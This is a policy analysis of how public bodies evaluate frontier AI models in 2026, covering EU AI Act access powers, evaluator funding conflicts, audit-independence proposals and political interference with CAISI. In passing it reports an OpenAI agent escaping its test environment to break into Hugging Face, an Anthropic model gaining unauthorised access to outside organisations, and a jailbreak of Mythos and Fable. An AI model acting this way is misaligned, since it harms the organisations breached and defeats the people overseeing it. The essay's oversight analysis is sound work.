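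Anthropic had a defensible reason for caution, since it considered the model dangerous and every extra user increases the risk of theft. When journalists asked how the Commission would protect such a model, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The US government also caused part of the delay. But the case still shows the weakness of voluntary access, because a company announced that its product threatened computer networks worldwide and then decided for itself which public authorities could check that claim.

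### What Brussels can demand

Since its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Office has not had to rely on invitations from labs. Article 92 of the AI Act gives it the power to evaluate general-purpose models, and the official text marks no changes to that article. The EU has amended the Act, but mainly in other provisions. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

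The office can evaluate a model if the documents it demanded under Article 91 are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most powerful models. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about the lab's internal tests and safeguards.

The request for access must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline, so a lab knows about an evaluation in advance and has some time to prepare for it.

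The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect. The Commission seems to have thought hard about the ways a lab can limit a test. The table compares access under the regulation with voluntary access.

| | AISI and CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Can the lab refuse? | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |
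| Depth of access | Whatever the lab grants | Can match that of the lab's own employees, including weights and source code |
| Limits on testing | Open to negotiation | The lab may not impose any that seriously hinder the evaluation |
| Can the lab record the tests? | Depends on the agreement | The Commission can order it to switch off logging |
| Information about training | AISI receives none | The office can demand documents |
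| Access before release | Common | Legally uncertain |

A lab can be fined just for refusing access, even if its model turns out to be harmless. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover, the same as for other breaches, which is 600 million euros for a lab with a turnover of 20 billion. Christoph put the maximum for refusing access at 1 percent.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If a model risks serious damage to health or safety and the lab appears to have broken the law, the Commission can temporarily keep the model off the market. It must give the lab at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

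The main doubt is whether the Act covers models that a lab has not released or uses only internally, because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers recent incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. If the Act applies only to released models, the AI Office can insist on access only after release, while AISI can ask for a model beforehand, when its findings are most useful.

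### The powers in use

So far the AI Office has publicly used only its power to demand information. Its August 2026 requests covered several things evaluators depend on labs for. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The answers could give the office its first systematic view of the agreements that labs and evaluators rarely publish.

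Virkkunen added that not every developer had received these questions, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it also means that goodwill can affect how a regulator with legal powers treats a lab.

The office's autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

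If the answers are also insufficient, the office will have legal grounds for an evaluation. No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by late November. At that point, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify labs' claims about themselves, since the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on the labs' own declarations.

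Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos 5 two months before these powers took effect, so that access was not a use of them either. The prospect of being compelled may still have encouraged the offer. In May the Commission's spokesperson had said that the Commission would secure access from August if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the offer.

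The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, Mätzler reports, and the Commission can bring in outside experts to carry out evaluations, either from an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it appoints them, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with others, any contracts with a lab over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. The lab can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert because of the objection only if the lab's evidence is unequivocal.

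These rules partly close the gap in the panel's own regulation, which covers only a member's personal contracts. If the Commission appointed a testing organisation, it would have to weigh that organisation's recent work for labs. It would not have to reject the organisation, and might need it anyway because there are so few qualified testers.

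## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

The Commission looks at outside testers' recent contracts with labs because an organisation that needs the labs' business has a reason to please them. Industry funding does not always create this incentive. Drug companies provide most of EMA's income, but a company cannot switch to a more lenient agency if EMA rejects its medicine.

### Taxpayers, fees and clients

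The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) runs almost entirely on public money. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) puts revenue at 161.9 million euros, of which the EU contributes 157.8 million (97.5 percent) and non-EU countries that take part in the agency's work contribute the rest. A food company therefore can't reward or punish EFSA through its income. The drawback is that extra applications bring EFSA more work but no more money, so companies may have to wait. The politicians who set the budget also have power over the agency.

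The European Medicines Agency (EMA) charges companies for assessing their medicines and monitoring them afterwards. Fees and charges make up about 91.5 percent of its 615.5 million euro budget for 2026, and the EU contributes 8.2 percent, according to the agency's *Funding* page. EUbusiness reported that the fee share was around 89 percent in 2023. EU law sets the fees, and companies owe them whether or not EMA's opinion is favourable.

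EMA therefore has little financial reason to please any one applicant. But it has a financial reason to keep the industry as a whole applying, which could make it too accommodating about speed or advice. National authorities share this interest because EMA expects to pay them 240.4 million euros, 39 percent of its budget, in 2026 for their part in the work.

A company that picks and pays its own assessor can hire someone else next time, which food and drug companies cannot do. Even without a threat or a bribe, the assessor knows that a reputation for severity will drive clients away. Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors in financial auditing and credit rating. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor directly (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They cite a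 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution control board.

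Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The system did have safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

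The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and lasted two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
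- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone would check their readings. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

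Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

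The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The pattern is also plausible, because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

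The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered. But this pay began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so something else could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues think each change works better alongside the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks would help less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

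The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### From chimneys to models

The experiment is a strong argument against relying on certification alone, since all the auditors who filed false reports were certified. Under a similar system for AI, a public body would assign evaluators to labs, pay the evaluators from a common fund and have someone else, such as AISI in Britain, repeat some of their tests.

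Repeat measurements work well when the result is a number. If an outside evaluator says a model completed 3 of 50 hacking tasks, AISI could run the same tasks on the same version to see whether it gets a similar result. It would be harder to check whether the evaluator was right to call a lab's plan for preventing theft of the model "adequate". Paying evaluators for accuracy might therefore push them towards the assessments that are easiest to repeat.

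Random assignment also needs enough candidates. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test the most advanced models, and several of those already work for labs. Changing evaluators every year would be wasteful, because each new one has to learn how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such complex work. A three-year term would give the evaluator time to learn the systems while preventing the lab from dismissing it.

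The cleaner water in Gujarat depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. The AI Office could penalize labs in a similar way, but AISI and CAISI cannot. In Britain or America, the new system might produce more honest reports without making any model safer, unless publicity put pressure on labs as penalties did on polluters in Gujarat.

### What AISI and CAISI have to spend

AISI and CAISI avoid the auditors' problem because taxpayers fund them, but published comparisons of their budgets disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reported an almost sixfold gap, using a figure of about $15 million for CAISI.

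Estimates of CAISI's budget differ mainly because of a loan. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress and has also borrowed $10 million from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer counts half the loan, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press leaves it out and uses $10 million. AISI puts its own budget at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at October 2026 exchange rates. This is 5.9 times the larger CAISI figure and 8.8 times the smaller one, so the Associated Press slightly understates the gap. Including half the loan gives a better estimate of what CAISI can spend this year, but not of what it can count on later.

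The gap will probably grow. Britain's October budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that money over three years, AISI would have about £106 million a year.

A small budget can make an evaluator dependent on labs even if it takes no money from them. An evaluator that cannot afford to run a test 50 times, or to build its own simulated network, has to rely more on the lab's results. ABC News reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Congress decides how much CAISI gets, so OpenAI was not buying a favourable report, but it is awkward for an evaluator when one of its prominent supporters is a company it tests.

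### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that does take money from labs. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, and in February 2026 new backers raised the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, along with charities, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

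The Alignment Project offers researchers outside the AI Security Institute (AISI) grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, as well as computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and AISI then announced 60 grants. One went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to researchers at Stanford who are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

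OpenAI supplied nearly half of the £12 million added to the grant fund in February. Nothing AISI or the government has published suggests that this money pays for AISI's model tests, and AISI lists its grants separately from its testing. If OpenAI withdrew, AISI could still test as many models but would have less money for grants.

The fund and the tests are connected through AISI's leaders, who are responsible for both. A director who has to approve a harsh report on an OpenAI model may remember that the next round of grants could depend on OpenAI. This pressure is probably weaker than AISI's need for access to the company's next model, but both give AISI a reason to soften its reports on OpenAI.

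When the fund launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that the fund's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence, but gave no example of a partner interfering. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment research "a global public good". AISI says the partners' money helps remove barriers that have held the research back. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed independent teams. These are good reasons for labs to fund alignment research, but they do not explain why AISI, which evaluates the labs' models, should collect the money.

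The fund's advisers also have interests that an agency like the EMA would want to record. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants. The UK government says the advisory board leads the project, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), in describing how grants were selected, mentions only its own team, the reviewers and the moderation board. If the advisers had no say over individual grants, their ties matter much less. AISI could settle this by publishing who stayed out of which decisions.

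In later years, governments may want some members of the 60 teams as independent experts on AI, and all of them will have received money from a fund that labs helped to finance. EFSA's 25 percent limit would not cover these grants, because it exempts private contributions to publicly funded projects. The amounts are small and the labs do not appear to choose the recipients, so barring these researchers from advising governments would be excessive, but they should declare the grants.

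AISI could keep the research and avoid most of the awkwardness by letting another public body run the fund. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main research funder, already backs it and routinely awards grants. AISI's scientists could still advise on which problems matter, but its directors would no longer have to ask OpenAI for money.

Labs can also give support in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026). That is three times AISI's annual budget, although credits cost a lab less to provide than their face value. The credits will not go to AISI, but the British government will rely on the two companies for help against biological threats while AISI tests whether their models make such threats worse.

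### Six companies and their auditors

The US government has asked companies to hire their own evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

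Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January for having minimum internal standards in place. The auditor will therefore be hired up to a month before the standards it might be expected to check are in place, and the company will write those standards itself. An auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason not to call them too weak. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

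The commitments that the White House published in December are in some ways looser than the system that failed in Gujarat. Auditors there needed a certificate, had to measure a fixed list of pollutants and had to send their report to the regulator by 15 February each year. The commitments contain no similar requirements. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

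The accord may still do some good. An auditor inside a lab could see records that no outsider sees now, and the board committee that is supposed to review compliance would have someone other than the lab's managers to ask. How much good it does depends largely on whom the companies choose. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one lab. A small testing company that works for three labs could lose a third of its income by offending one of them, but it may be better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model.

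The labs could make their auditors more credible without waiting for a law. They could publish the auditor's name, the fee and the scope of the work, and send the findings to CAISI and the board at the same time. A fixed three-year contract would also help, because a lab could not dismiss an auditor after one unwelcome report.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed client

An evaluator's funding can damage trust even when a computer marks the answers. In November 2024, the research non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark (standard test) of several hundred original mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent.

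Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

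OpenAI could not have bought more lenient grading, because each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The worry was that OpenAI had seen the problems beforehand. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power. But readers would have treated the December score more cautiously if they had known about the funding from the start.

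Epoch AI could have avoided most of the trouble by refusing the secrecy clause and withholding a large share of the test problems from its client. A lab that wants an honest score gives up very little by accepting these terms. A government that commissions outside tests should ask for both, and should also ask the testers which of their other clients' contracts they can't discuss.

### A clearinghouse, a licence or a levy

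*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recorded the concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire. NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing. Later, more detailed proposals differ mainly in who would choose the evaluator and whether labs would have to take part.

| | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Can a lab stay out? |
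|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Yes |
| Clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Labs that opt in | Yes |
| Draft bill on licensing | Probably the lab, from licensed organisations | Probably the lab | No |
| Levy with public assignment | A public body | All leading labs | No |

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to labs, and labs that opted in would pay a fee to finance it. The proposal says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they select. This is accurate for the private auditing market but overstated as a general claim, because AISI and CAISI choose many of their own tests. Neutral assignment of private auditors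 would stop labs from choosing lenient ones.

The opt-in fee is the scheme's weak point, because a lab with poor safeguards can decline to join. The clearinghouse would then produce honest reports only on the labs that least needed them. The Gujarat plants could not opt out, because the law required an audit and the experiment determined who would do it. A government could encourage labs to join by buying AI services only from those in the scheme, which would matter a good deal to companies that want defence contracts.

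The think tank favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That is also an argument against its proposed clearinghouse, which would be a federal body. An administration might be able to protect a favoured lab by influencing which auditor the lab got, without interfering in the audit itself. Drawing auditors' names at random, in public, would make that much harder.

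The licensing plan comes from a bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As Transformer describes it, CAISI would leave NIST and license "independent verification organizations" to audit models. Labs would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI. The bill had not been introduced when Transformer described it, and the two representatives have tried to pass parts of it separately.

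One advantage of the bill over the accord and the clearinghouse is that it would be compulsory. But if labs could choose among the licensed organisations, the bill would recreate the old system in Gujarat, where false reports were common even though the board could take away an auditor's certificate. The threat of losing a licence does little to deter false reports unless somebody checks the auditors' work. CAISI would therefore need to spend part of its $100 million on repeating a random sample of their tests, and the bill would need to give it enough access to do so.

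A pooled fund would break the financial tie between a lab and its evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent non-profit should run the fund, take advice from industry and civil society, and decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods assessors may use. Industry's advice would be useful on security but risky on methods, because a lab could argue against tests its models are likely to fail.

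A government could go further and fund evaluations through a compulsory levy on labs. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar scheme, which charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income for their own supervision. Net income would be a bad basis for an AI levy, since a lab that spent heavily and reported a loss would pay nothing. Turnover would work better, and the EU's AI Act already uses it to calculate fines.

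Suppose outside evaluations cost £50 million a year, and the government divides the bill among five labs in proportion to their turnover. The largest has 40 percent of the combined turnover, so it pays £20 million, whatever the evaluators find. If its turnover doubles while the others' stays the same, its bill rises to about £29 million and theirs fall, but the total is still £50 million. Fixing the total matters because a levy set as a percentage of sales would give evaluators more money whenever the labs grew.

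A levy would also be an unreliable source of income because so few labs would pay it. If the largest lab withheld its payment while it challenged the levy in court, the evaluators would lose 40 percent of their income. EMA faces less of this risk because many companies pay its fees. A government would have to guarantee the money and recover it later. The labs would probably also ask for a say in how the evaluators spend it, but the law should give them only the right to see the accounts.

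A levy would not give evaluators access to models either. In Britain a lab could pay its share and still refuse to give the assigned evaluator its latest model. The EU is better placed, since the AI Office can already choose outside experts and compel a lab to give them access. The office's own staff could also repeat one in five of the experts' tests, without telling the experts which ones, a check that Gujarat's old system lacked.

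## Political control of government evaluators

Funding an evaluator through taxes or a levy would free it from depending on labs for money, but politicians would still decide its budget. Ministers can also choose its director, set its remit and decide what it may publish. They can ignore its findings too, and the evaluator's reports would not show that they had done so.

A lab that wants a milder evaluator can therefore go to the minister instead. Suppose a lab is planning a large data centre, and its chief executive tells the minister that the evaluator's blunt reports are scaring off investors. The minister asks to see future reports before they are published, and they become milder. Rules on shares, recusal and cooling-off periods would not have prevented this, because none of the evaluator's staff has an interest to declare. A minister might also intervene without a lab's prompting, for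 instance because she fears that hostile states would learn from the reports.

American officials used several of these levers on CAISI in 2026.

### A director removed within days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. He lost the post within days, though accounts differ on whether he had started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. Both accounts could be right, since Burns may still have been in onboarding four days into the job.

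Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

It was reasonable to object to Burns's appointment, because CAISI's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors'. But the usual rules on shares and recusal apply to anyone who comes from a lab, and the Commerce Department did not cite a conflict of interest. It thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction. If the White House did remove him because it disliked Anthropic, other specialists would have to consider, before taking a job at CAISI, whether their former employer might fall out of favour.

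Fall, his replacement, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term.

### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new system for testing models and put other agencies in charge of it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber security agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a lab could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

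The order does not mention CAISI. It only requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. Daniel Remler, who helped annotate the order for the Washington national security think tank CNAS in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-leader, given its experience. His colleague James Sanders pointed out that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results. If the whole process is classified, the public has to trust that the NSA is choosing the right models. Sanders also noted that the order covers hacking but not biological weapons, and does not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

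The order's history suggests how industry can influence testing without contacting an evaluator. An earlier draft asked for 90 days' access for testing, which some industry officials considered too long for their release schedules. According to CNAS, the leading labs had already reviewed that draft when David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly got Trump to withdraw it at the last moment. The version Trump signed asked for 30 days. Sacks had warned that heavy regulation would slow America down in its race with China, so he may have agreed with the companies rather than acted for them.

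The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not say which organisations should do the technical work and provided no new money for it. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the administration implemented the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share the results within government.

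The halt came as concern grew in government that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold some details, and a foreign government can learn even from a bare score which model is worth stealing. But AISI had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview two months earlier without giving attackers instructions. Security concerns therefore justify removing details or delaying a report until the lab has fixed a weakness, but not withholding every result.

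CAISI had no legal duty to publish, so the instruction probably broke no law. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never provided for public transparency about the tests.

The halt was also only partial. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones", while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

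Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, so keeping the results secret would have protected less. But if CAISI publishes full evaluations only of Chinese models, readers will learn about weak safeguards in those models and not in American ones. The overall picture could be misleading even if every report were accurate, as when companies left pesticide studies out of their EU dossiers.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue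 its work and publish its research "to the extent possible", which would still allow officials to withhold anything they considered sensitive.

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent the Commerce Secretary a more critical letter. Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's AI Action Plan it was supposed to publish them as appropriate. Fear of helping hackers would not explain this, because attackers gain nothing from learning whether a model repeats Communist Party talking points. There may be an innocent explanation for Kimi K3, since the two institutes said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a few cyber tests.

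### Two Anthropic models go offline

The same week that the publication halt was reported, Anthropic released Fable, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say people could "jailbreak" Mythos and Fable, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The government imposed export controls on both models the following night, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

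The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign citizen, including its own employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. It could not readily separate Americans from everyone else, so it took both models offline for all users.

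Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. They also complained that the company had ignored the June order and had earlier given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company said Anthropic had already withdrawn the foreign organisation's access. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that Anthropic reviewed the jailbreak and found it involved asking the model to read a program's code and point out flaws. Other public models could do this too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

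The real motive for the controls remains disputed. According to CFR's *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people blame the access Anthropic gave to a South Korean telecoms company, while others see the controls as a continuation of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The officials' comments do not settle the question, because they mixed security concerns with complaints about Anthropic's attitude.

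Amazon's role is also hard to interpret. It invests heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also develops its own. Jassy may simply have been reporting a danger. But the episode shows that a company with several commercial interests in a lab can reach a cabinet minister directly, and that this can lead to harsher treatment of the lab as well as leniency.

The June order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export law to require licences for two frontier models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

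On 26 June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the remaining controls, including those on Fable 5, on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated changes of policy. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

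In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, leaving the next company without guidance on what it has to do.

### What CAISI's tests contributed

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the models' capabilities and that his office appears to have tested the affected model days before it went offline. But it attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The timing fits this account, since Jassy's call came only about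 a day before the letter and left CAISI little time to reproduce the jailbreak and compare the result with other models' behavior.

CAISI was more involved afterwards. Its staff took part in talks with Anthropic on 15 June, and it tested both the safeguards the models had before the controls and the new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

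These tests may have helped Anthropic get its models back, but they were not the official reason for lifting the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the export control bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it. CAISI's results could have contributed to that evaluation, but his announcement did not explain how the bureau reached its conclusion.

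The public thus learned CAISI's verdict on the safeguards from Anthropic, the company CAISI had tested. If CAISI considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the government would have had trouble justifying the controls by calling those safeguards weak. If CAISI also had reservations, Anthropic had an obvious reason to leave them out. A short report from CAISI, without details of the jailbreak, would have let outsiders judge both the company and the government.

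### From the Commerce Department towards the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which presented Fall as CAISI's next director without saying the role was temporary. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted him, but the official account is that he resigned.

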